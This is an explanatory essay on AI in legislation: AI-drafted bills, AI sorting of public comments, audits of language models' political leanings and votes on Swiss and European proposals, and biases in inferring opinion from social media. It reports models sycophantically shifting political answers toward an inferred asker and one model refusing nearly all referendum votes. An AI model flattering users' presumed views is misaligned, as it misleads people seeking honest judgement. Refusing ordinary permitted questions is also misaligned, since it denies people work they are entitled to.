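An AI system can draft a proposed law, summarise the text or what people say about it, advise legislators to pass or reject it, or decide whether it passes. Most current use is for drafting and summarising.

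The New York assembly member Clyde Vanel and the US representative Ro Khanna said in 2023 that they had used chatbots for drafting, and in 2024 the Arizona representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, describes a Politico investigation in which four staff members involved in drafting said that AI use was becoming routine in the House of Representatives.

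The House's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text, has to correct AI drafts. An anonymous person who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers take longer to fix an AI draft than they would have taken to write the bill themselves. The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It now has 78 lawyers, 58 per cent of whom have less than ten years' experience there. The complaint comes from only one person, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But easier drafting will probably also produce more drafts that somebody has to read.

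A machine that drafts a bill can settle questions that nobody meant to leave to it. If a councillor asks a chatbot for a bill closing the town centre to cars, the chatbot has to define "car", and its definition may determine whether a florist's van can get in. That definition will stand unless the councillor reads the draft carefully enough to notice it and change it.

Human drafters raise the same problem. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) notes that staff often write legislators' bills, and that lobbyists frequently supply text that legislators adopt with few changes. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, but he feared that legislators who rely on it too much would stop thinking problems through.

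US federal agencies use AI mainly for summarising. Before issuing a rule, an agency usually has to invite public comments. There can be a great many of these, and some may be fake. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a Society of Environmental Journalists digest of a Bloomberg article, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by category and sentiment.

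Former federal officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with such tools. The law requires agencies to reach decisions by reasoning, and it is generally impossible to trace how current AI systems reach theirs. The risk seems small if officials read the sorted comments and give their own reasons, which a court can review. A larger danger is that a sentiment label omits the most useful part of a comment. Public comment is not a vote, so one engineer who finds a flaw in a proposed safety rule may matter more than a thousand people who merely dislike it, but a tool that returned only "opposes" would treat them all alike.

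### Advising and deciding

Advice from AI can be controversial even when a human makes the decision. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies should be allowed to attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that AI-generated answers should not guide the government. Coglianese summarised the public reaction for NPR: "We elected a president, not an algorithm." But Lee held the office and took responsibility for the policy, so citing Gemini did not make his position illegitimate, though it was a poor argument for anyone who had no reason to trust Gemini on the matter.

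Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate any law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare, summarise and draft laws. The amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both houses and then the approval of California's voters.

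Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced a human decision. Suppose a chatbot writes a bill, an aide checks the spelling, and every member votes for it unread. One could argue that humans decided because each member cast a vote. If one argues instead that nobody decided because nobody read the bill, then a lobbyist's bill that passes unread has the same defect, yet the amendment would leave it in force. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told NPR that such a rule has to state precisely what is forbidden and to whom. A duty to disclose how AI contributed to a bill would be easier to enforce, but members could still pass the bill without reading it.

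In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued about a much larger transfer of power. Mills reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

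Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The executives' public positions on the principle of human control are close.

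According to Mills, people who favour handing some decisions to machines often point to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The argument works for driving because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and anyone can count them. It is weaker for laws, because residents who agree about every effect of a car ban may still disagree about whether to have one.

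Amodei's distinction is also hard to apply to an AI that judges laws. Reading and rating a bill is a task that an AI can complete from beginning to end. If the council then passes every bill the AI rates highly, the AI is governing the town.

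## What language models say when asked whether a policy is good

Councillors who want an AI's opinion of the car ban can paste the bill into a chatbot and ask whether it is good, without first collecting votes, forecasts or old statutes. The answer will depend partly on the text the model learned from and how its developers trained it afterwards. Before chatbots were common, some researchers tried to teach a model moral verdicts directly.

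### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action and got back a short moral verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi labelled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong".

Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most came from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), which paid crowdworkers to judge situations taken from sources such as the internet forum Reddit. Jiang and colleagues started with a language model that already did well on common-sense questions. They trained it to reproduce the crowdworkers' verdict on each situation, both as a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and as a phrase such as "it's rude".

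*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of the Delphi paper, reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of examples held back from training. OpenAI's GPT-3 matched 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included sample answers, so its first score was probably low partly because the prompt didn't show what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

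Visitors soon found strange answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents and objected only when the amount was $15 billion. People also easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

Jiang and colleagues looked for bias by giving Delphi 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. It rejected 1.3 per cent of them overall, but about 6 per cent of those about groups such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers wrote instead that each group "should have" the right, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Poor people often can't exercise their rights, so the model may have treated the original statements as descriptions of the world. Delphi's answers also reflected the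 views of the people who had supplied its judgements, mainly educated white Americans. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

### Verdicts from a Reddit forum

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used verdicts given without pay on a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask others whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements. Language models struggled to predict the judgements from the stories. They did considerably better on a second dataset of 10,000 dilemmas, in which annotators had picked the less ethical of two briefly described actions.

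Part of the difficulty is that users often disagree, and half the stories have eight judgements or fewer. If 60% of the whole forum would take one side on a story, that side would fail to win a majority among eight randomly chosen users about four times in ten. A model could then predict the forum's opinion correctly and still get the recorded verdict wrong.

The users also choose which stories to judge, and they hear only one side. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) examined about 1.26 million verdicts from the same forum, of which 64 per cent cleared the poster. Posters who described themselves as men were more likely to get a guilty verdict than those who said they were women. This might be prejudice, or the men might have done worse things. Either way, a model trained on the verdicts could learn to treat being a man as evidence of guilt.

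### What Delphi's verdicts mean

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a system like Delphi can at best reproduce what a poll of its annotators would have found at the time. Because it outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of our annotators disapprove", it presents some people's attitudes as moral facts. Talat and colleagues add that telling people an action is wrong is a moral prescription, whatever the system's builders intended.

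Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgements, because they deny that morality has an answer that can be checked. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close, but anyone could check it by weighing the ox. They note that most people in parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on those people's judgements could learn the hostility. They call the result "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or argue back. It is also unclear who is responsible for a bad verdict, since the crowdworkers never saw the case.

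Jiang and colleagues reply that they meant Delphi to describe moral judgements, and that publishing the crowdworkers' judgements does not mean endorsing them. They based the design on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's verdicts on particular cases. They argue that learning from cases leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing down rules would, but concede that it passes on prejudices the crowdworkers share. Rawls later held that people should revise their principles of justice and their judgements in light of each other. Jiang and colleagues tried this too, by adding ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert to one version of Delphi. That version did 3.7 per cent better on morally charged trick questions and 2.0 per cent worse on ordinary ones.

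Rewording Delphi's verdicts as predictions, such as "about nine in ten of Delphi's annotators would call this action wrong", would settle part of this dispute, because anyone could test a claim about annotators. The correction for prejudice is harder to reconcile with learning from people. Jiang and colleagues assumed in their human rights test that every group should have every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That is a good standard, but they did not get it from the crowdworkers, and they used it to decide which of the model's learned judgements were errors.

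### How later training changes a model's opinions

Companies make today's chatbots by first training a base model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train that model further on human feedback, using a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons of answers. Neither stage relies mainly on lists of moral verdicts. Raters may prefer an answer because it is clear or polite, or because they agree with it.

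Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the opinions of models before and after such training. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability that the model assigned to each option with the share of respondents who had chosen it.

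Their score gives credit for near misses. Suppose everyone in a group picks "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that puts all its probability on the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67 for that question, and one that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0. Averaged over all the questions, an early base model and a later model trained on feedback, both from OpenAI, scored as follows:

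| Group of Americans | Base model (davinci) | Feedback-trained model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model came closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the later model to liberals and people on high incomes. But the later model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, because it typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, whereas people in any group disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which exaggerates liberal opinion. All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

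OpenAI had reported that its raters were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups that all the models matched poorly. This would fit with raters passing on their views to the models, but Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm it because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. The two models in the table also differed in more than their feedback training. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to its base models, so feedback does not always have this effect.

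### Recent audits of political leaning

Models released since then still lean left on most questionnaires. *Large Means Left*, a 2025 study by Exler and colleagues, compared models' answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire with the parties' answers. Every model tested agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones, and larger models leaned further left. How large this lean looks depends on what it is compared with. By the study's measure, the seats in the German parliament leaned 37 per cent to the right, further from the centre than Llama 3 70B's leftward lean in English.

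The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it was between 85 and 93 per cent.

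Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They also asked the models which answer the asker wanted, and the models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time even with no information about the asker. If this explanation is right, part of the usual left lean comes from a guess that the asker is a researcher who expects left-wing answers. The models may instead have taken the opening phrase as an instruction to answer like a Republican, which would be role-play rather than sycophancy. In either case, two councillors from different parties could get opposite verdicts on the same bill if they described themselves when asking.

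The laboratories' own tests measure even-handedness rather than a model's opinion of a policy. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that sends a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and grades whether it helps both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 66 per cent. Anthropic's own model graded the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 did the grading instead, and the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

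OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that imitates real conversations with ChatGPT. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 showed less bias on its tests than its earlier models. OpenAI and Anthropic both had commercial and political reasons to publish good results. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic's announcement came while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

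A model could get full marks on Anthropic's test by writing equally good speeches for and against the car ban, without saying whether the ban was a good idea. During training, Anthropic also rewards Claude for answers that would not let a reader identify it as liberal or conservative. If that training fully succeeded, Claude could not give a verdict on any bill that divides people along party lines. Even-handedness is a sensible aim for a chatbot with millions of users, but it conflicts with using the chatbot to judge laws.

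### Models voting on real proposals

Some studies ask a model to vote on real bills, while others use real bills without asking the model whether they are good. For example, Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, had a model read parliamentary debates on three Canadian bills and suggest liberal and conservative policies.

Switzerland is a good place to try this because its citizens vote on national proposals several times a year and receive an official booklet about each one. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 proposals voted on between March 2021 and March 2026 and required a yes or no answer to each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time when given only the short summary in German, so the main results cover the other eight models.

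OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the voters on 47 of the 48 proposals, and xAI's Grok agreed on 29. Barmettler's figures imply that voters rejected 26 proposals, so a program that always answered no would have matched 26 results. Grok came close to doing that, voting yes only three times, and Mistral's model voted yes eight times. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias against change rather than a left-wing or right-wing view.

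Barmettler also gave models a Swiss questionnaire about general policy, on which they agreed most with left-wing parties, as in earlier audits. On the referendums, most of the models were closest to centre and centre-right parties. He concludes that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious about concrete proposals with costs.

Memory could explain much of this. The models were probably trained on news reports of the results, and a model that repeated those results would agree most with the parties that were usually on the winning side, which in Switzerland are often the centrist ones. Barmettler checked for memory by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched 80 per cent of the earlier results and 75 per cent of the later ones, while Llama matched 75 per cent of the earlier results and 62.5 per cent of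 the later ones. But there were only eight later votes for each model. Nearly all 48 votes were held before GPT-5.4 came out, so the check can't show whether its 47 matches came from memory.

The models' answers also changed with the language of the booklet. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of proposals, and Claude on 94 per cent. Llama did so on only 58 per cent and Mistral's model on 50 per cent. Llama answered yes on 65 per cent of proposals in German and 94 per cent in Italian. Longer booklets with arguments from both sides made less difference. Across the three lengths of text, models gave consistent answers on 81 to 96 per cent of proposals, though Grok answered yes more often when given the full text.

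In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right, so a concrete proposal does not always move a model towards the centre. However, most of these models were small or old, and a motion that urges the government to act may give less detail about costs than a Swiss booklet.

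A model can also agree with a party on many votes simply because it supports most proposals. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two large models that were not told to represent anyone supported all but four of 47 proposals. Their votes were closest to those of the centre-left and liberal groups, but a model that supports nearly every proposal will mostly agree with any group that supports most of them, whatever the proposals contain.

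Chen and colleagues tested the effect of party labels separately, by changing which party a motion was attributed to while keeping its text the same. Most models were less likely to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing or far-right party, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Rewording the instruction to vote sometimes changed the smaller models' answers, but rarely those of the two OpenAI models. A council could hide the sponsor's name before asking a model for a verdict, though the text might still reveal the party.

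### What agreement with the majority would show

If GPT-5.4 had matched 47 of the 48 Swiss results without ever having read about them, that would be strong evidence that it could predict what Swiss majorities decide, but it would not show that the 47 decisions were good. A model learns from much of the same news and argument that voters read, so it may share their mistakes.

Matching the result of a vote is also a poor measure of how far a model agrees with the voters. The winning side's share in the Swiss referendums ranged from 50.4 to 84.1 per cent, and a match counts the same whatever the share. On the closest vote, a model that matched the result disagreed with nearly half the voters. Santurkar and colleagues' method would show this disagreement, because it compares the model's probabilities with the whole distribution of people's answers.

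Disagreement between a model and voters is no easier to interpret than agreement. When Grok rejected a proposal that the Swiss had approved, its answer might have reflected a drawback that voters overlooked, or just a tendency to say no. To find out, someone would have to examine its reasons and the proposal's likely effects, which is the work that people hoped to avoid by asking for a verdict. An easier first check is to ask again in another language or as a supporter of another party. If the answer changes, it is not evidence of whether the proposal is good.

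If a bill goes to a referendum, the council will learn what the majority thinks anyway. A model's verdict would be more useful on the thousands of bills that never go to a popular vote. But matching past referendums is a reason to rely on the model for those bills only if they are similar to the ones people voted on.

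## Whether online discussion shows what the public thinks

Most bills never go to a referendum, and pollsters ask about only a few of them. But people argue online about almost everything, so an AI could read their posts and estimate support for a bill. These posts can differ from what the public thinks for four reasons. Some people do not use a given platform, and those who do post at very different rates. Some users keep quiet because they expect others to disagree. A ranking algorithm also decides which posts most users see, and therefore which ones they can answer and repeat.

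### How 55 per cent of residents become 32 per cent of posts

Suppose all 1,000 residents of the town use one online forum, and none of the accounts is fake. Each strong opponent of the car ban writes 20 posts about it, and each strong supporter writes 10. Residents with mild views write half a post each on average.

| View of the ban | Residents | Posts each | Total posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | 80 | 10 | 800 |
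| Mildly for | 470 | 0.5 | 235 |
| Mildly against | 350 | 0.5 | 175 |
| Strongly against | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

Although 55 per cent of residents support the ban, only 32 per cent of the 3,210 posts favour it. The 18 per cent of residents with strong views write 87 per cent of the posts. Collecting more text would not close this gap, because in a city of a million people with the same habits, 32 per cent of posts would still favour the ban.

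Counting posts gives a strong opponent 40 times the weight of a mild one and twice the weight of a strong supporter. Some people believe strong views should count for more, but nobody chose these weights, which depend partly on who has time to post and enjoys posting.

Counting each author once reduces this distortion. Suppose 90 per cent of residents with strong views post at least once, and 20 per cent of those with mild views do. Of the resulting 326 authors, 166, or 51 per cent, favour the ban, which is much closer to the 55 per cent support among residents. But half of the authors hold strong views, and the result is close partly because similar numbers of residents feel strongly on each side. If 200 of the 450 opponents felt strongly instead of 100, support would still be 55 per cent among residents but only 42 per cent among authors.

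### Who uses a platform and who posts

These posting rates are invented, but surveys of real users show a similar pattern. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses the American National Election Studies, which interview random samples of US citizens and so include people who never post. Respondents (7,449 after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election) reported how they had voted, which platforms they used and, for Facebook and Twitter (now X), how often they posted about politics.

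Törnberg could therefore compare a platform's users with its posts without collecting any posts. He weighted each respondent by an approximate number of posts, from 0 for people who never posted about politics to 20 for those who did so several times a day. If these are monthly figures, they probably understate how much the heaviest posters write, since two posts a day make 60 a month.

In 2020, Democratic voters' share of political posts on Twitter exceeded Republican voters' share by about 45 percentage points. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of roughly 50 points. The national margin between the two parties' presidential candidates moved by only about six points between those elections. Twitter's users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but Democrats had become much less likely to post. An AI that inferred public opinion from posts in both years would have found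 a large political shift, even though the main change was in who was posting.

The surveys also measured affective polarisation, the gap between respondents' ratings of their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gave one party 90 and the other 10 had a gap of 80. On both platforms, people with larger gaps posted more about politics. Posting fell in every group between 2020 and 2024, but the link between posting and polarisation grew stronger, especially on Twitter/X.

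Törnberg's study is descriptive, so it can't show whether hostility makes people post or posting makes them hostile. It also relies on people's memory of their own habits. Someone who detests the other party may have no firm view on a car ban, so online discussion of a local bill could be less skewed, or could overrepresent the people the bill annoys.

An AI's picture of public opinion also depends on which platforms it reads. Reddit and TikTok had the largest Democratic advantages among their users in 2024, while YouTube's users were close to the general population in age and sex. An AI cannot learn the views of people who use no social media by reading more platforms, and the share of such people rose by about 12 points among those aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30.

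### Three per cent of accounts, a third of the comments

In a 2024 review, the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compare social media to a funhouse mirror that makes extreme views look normal. beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic content* includes the abstract. One of the review's most repeated figures is that 3 per cent of accounts are toxic and produce 33 per cent of all content. This does not necessarily mean that a third of what people read online is abuse.

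The figure comes from Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*. They collected 2.2 billion Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and scored their toxicity with an automatic classifier. After leaving out adult communities, comments in other languages and very short or long comments, they labelled an account abusive if it had written at least one comment with a very high toxicity score. By this rule, 3.1 per cent of accounts were abusive, and they wrote 33.3 per cent of all comments. But toxic comments made up only 0.8 per cent of the total, so only about one in 40 of the abusive accounts' comments was toxic.

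Part of this concentration follows from the rule, since someone who writes 5,000 comments has far more chances to write a toxic one than someone who writes five. Kumar and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of toxic comments to accounts that each posted only a handful of them, so a few fanatics did not write most of the abuse. The classifier also made mistakes. A check by hand found that 72 per cent of the comments from abusive accounts that passed the final threshold were toxic.

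Two other figures in the review also measure something narrower than opinion. The claim that 1 per cent of communities start 74 per cent of online conflicts comes from *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018), by Srijan Kumar, William Hamilton and colleagues, which studied members of one Reddit community going to another to attack it. The claim that 0.1 per cent of users share 80 per cent of fake news comes from a 2019 study by Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues of how a sample of American voters used Twitter during the 2016 election. Neither study shows what share of posts for or against a policy comes from a few people.

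Figures on political posts are more relevant. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory*, from the University of Bath, reports that over 90 per cent of online political content comes from the most active 10 per cent of users. That is even more concentrated than in the town, where the 18 per cent with strong views write 87 per cent of the posts.

Deleting the posts of toxic accounts would therefore be a poor way to make online discussion representative. On Reddit, it would remove a third of all comments, most of them harmless, and keep all the comments from polite people who post 20 times a day.

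### People who stay silent

In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, so even more of them keep quiet. She called this the spiral of silence.

In the town, the spiral could even silence a majority. Supporters of the car ban who read the forum see that two posts in three are against it. If all 550 supporters concluded they were outnumbered and posted half as often, the share of posts in favour would fall from 32 to 19 per cent, and newcomers would have even more reason to think hardly anyone wanted the ban.

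People do misjudge support for laws by this much. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which 6,119 Americans estimated national support for a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The average guess was 37 per cent, while actual support was 67 per cent. Uncertainty alone might draw guesses towards 50 per cent, but it would not take them below that.

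Landgren and colleagues tested whether the error could arise because people mix mainly with those who agree with them. This would explain why opponents underestimate support, but it would also make supporters overestimate it, and they don't. The explanation works only if supporters have unusually many opponents among their contacts. News coverage that overrepresents criticism would also produce the pattern, but the evidence for such coverage is mixed, so the cause remains uncertain.

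Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed active members of political communities on Reddit, because reading posts could not reveal the views people had kept to themselves. A language model proposed contentious topics, such as abortion rights and military spending, and community members checked that they were suitable for discussion. Each participant chose the side they agreed with and estimated whether most of the community agreed too. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed their view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to post it.

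The final data consist of 439 responses from 58 people in twelve communities. When participants did not think that most members shared their view, they were unlikely to post it or undecided in 72.1 per cent of cases. But many people rarely post about anything, and participants were also unlikely to post or undecided in about half of the cases where they thought that most members agreed. The difference is roughly 20 to 25 percentage points, which is still large.

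Participants stayed silent less often in communities they saw as diverse and more often where moderators removed more posts. Upvotes on Reddit are anonymous, and participants would have upvoted just over half of the minority opinions they would not post. A machine that counted upvotes as well as comments might therefore capture more people's views, though participants were less willing to upvote opinions they thought unpopular.

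Zhao and colleagues also compared the political views of members of r/politics, a large forum for US political news, with the links posted there. Of the links to news outlets with a known political leaning, 74.4 per cent went to liberal ones, while 58.6 per cent of the 218 active members surveyed called themselves liberal. Part of this gap may exist because members who aren't liberal are more likely to stay silent. A few liberals posting many links could also contribute, as could conservatives linking to liberal newspapers, since people don't always share the political leaning of the outlets they link to.

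The survey is small, and its participants described what they would do in a hypothetical case. Zhao and colleagues also describe a real case from 2019, when a racist photograph of Virginia's governor surfaced. Social media users seemed united in condemning him, and leading politicians called on him to resign. A poll then found that Virginians, especially Black Virginians, were more inclined to keep him in office than the online reaction had suggested.

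Even people who post may not say quite what they think. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) asked social media users how their posts differed from their private opinions, drawing on 390 survey responses and 20 interviews. People were less likely to express an opinion if they had a large audience or felt little support from their audience. Those who did express one often adjusted it to fit what they thought was the group's view. Counting each user once cannot correct for this, because it still counts the adjusted opinion.

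### What ranking algorithms show

A platform that ranks posts by popularity puts those with the most clicks, likes and shares first. Readers mostly look at the top of the list, so a post that gets an early lead tends to keep it.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop using a small news site built for the purpose. A visitor sees a ranked list of articles, clicks one and may then highlight it, which stands for liking or sharing. The article earns one point for a click, or 1 + η points if the visitor also highlights it, where η is the platform's reward for active engagement. A second setting, λ, controls personalisation. At zero everyone sees the same ranking, and at one the ranking shown to left-wing visitors depends only on what left-wing visitors do.

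The reward matters because people with extreme views highlight posts more often. Suppose a click earns one point and a highlight earns η = 100. A calm post about the car ban gets 200 clicks and one highlight, for 300 points. An angry post gets 50 clicks and ten highlights, for 1,050 points. The angry post ranks higher even though it got a quarter as many clicks.

D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated many combinations of personalisation and reward for highlights, then tested two of them on hundreds of people. With strong personalisation and a large reward for highlights, participants read more extreme news than with neither, and the left and right differed more in what they read. The experiment changed both settings together, so it can't separate their effects. It also measured what people read, not what they came to believe. Large field experiments during the 2020 US election found that changes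 to ranking strongly affected what people saw but had limited short-term effects on their attitudes. If this is generally true, ranking could make online discussion look more extreme without making the public more extreme.

One powerful user can provide a similar boost. The University of Bath cites a Financial Times analysis that linked the popularity on X of Rupert Lowe, a right-wing British politician, to reposts by the platform's owner, Elon Musk. Lowe had about a third as many followers as Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, but eight of his posts that Musk reshared received more than 10 million views.

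An AI with access to every post could ignore the ranking and count all posts equally, but the people who wrote them would still have adapted to the ranking. Kanik and Hakobyan (2024), in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, model users who want to get likes as well as to express themselves honestly. In a divided society, neutral users post partisan views because more readers will like them. In a united one, users with strong views post neutral ones for the same reason. Personalisation reduces this distortion in the model because it shows people's posts to readers who already agree with them. So the ranking that made participants in D'Ignazi's experiment read more extreme news might also let people write more honestly. Kanik and Hakobyan's result is theoretical, and real users may care less about likes than the model assumes.

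### Predicting elections from Twitter

Elections can test how well online discussion reflects public opinion, because the discussion can be compared with the vote. An early test suggested that the two match closely. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 tweets that mentioned a German party or leading politician in the weeks before the 2009 federal election. They used each party's share of mentions to forecast its share of the vote, counting praise and attacks alike. The forecast missed by 1.65 percentage points on average, which was nearly as accurate as the final polls.

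The match was surprising, because 4 per cent of the users had written more than 40 per cent of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues suggested that the large number of participants might have made the messages as a whole more representative. Earlier studies of political message boards had found no such match.

In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011) repeated the count with tweets they had collected themselves. For the same six parties and dates, the average error was 1.51 percentage points. Then they added the Pirate Party, which had no seats in parliament but many supporters online. It received 34.8 per cent of the mentions, more than any other party, so the original method would have predicted that it would win the election. It received 2.1 per cent of the vote, and the average error rose to more than nine points.

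Excluding the Pirates because everyone knew they would do badly would make the method depend on polling, since people knew this largely from polls. The error also varied with the days Jungherr and colleagues included, ranging from 1.5 to 3.3 points for the original six parties. In reply, Tumasjan and colleagues said that Twitter should complement polls rather than replace them.

The computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello had tried similar methods on the 2008 US presidential election, and they predicted that Barack Obama would win every state, including Texas, which he lost by about 12 points. Young people in cities were overrepresented among Twitter users, and they strongly favoured Obama. In *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, Gayo-Avello (2012) reviewed the field and found no paper that had forecast an election before it happened. Researchers had chosen their methods after they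 knew the result, and rarely published failures. Many compared their accuracy with random guessing, even though predicting a win for the incumbent is often right. They also ignored that their data included only people who chose to tweet.

His review does include some results more favorable to online data. O'Connor and colleagues found in 2010 that the balance of positive and negative words on Twitter correlated with polls of consumer confidence and presidential approval, but not with polls for the 2008 election. Gayo-Avello's *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* covers ten studies of 16 elections, according to *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021). The meta-analysis concludes that simple methods gave inconsistent results when researchers tried them again.

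Later researchers took some of his advice. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015) forecast that year's British general election in advance, using tweets collected at least a month before the vote. It predicted a hung parliament with Labour as the largest party, but the Conservatives won a majority. Most polls also missed that result, so this failure does not show that Twitter was worse than polling.

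Some of the early failures came from crude tools. Gayo-Avello complained that programs for detecting sentiment were barely better than chance and failed on humour and sarcasm. Current language models are far better at telling whether a post supports a bill. But reading posts more accurately does not recover the opinions of people who posted nothing, and it would not have corrected for how much the Pirate Party's supporters posted. Most bills also have no election result that would reveal an error of that size.

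### Reweighting and the Xbox poll

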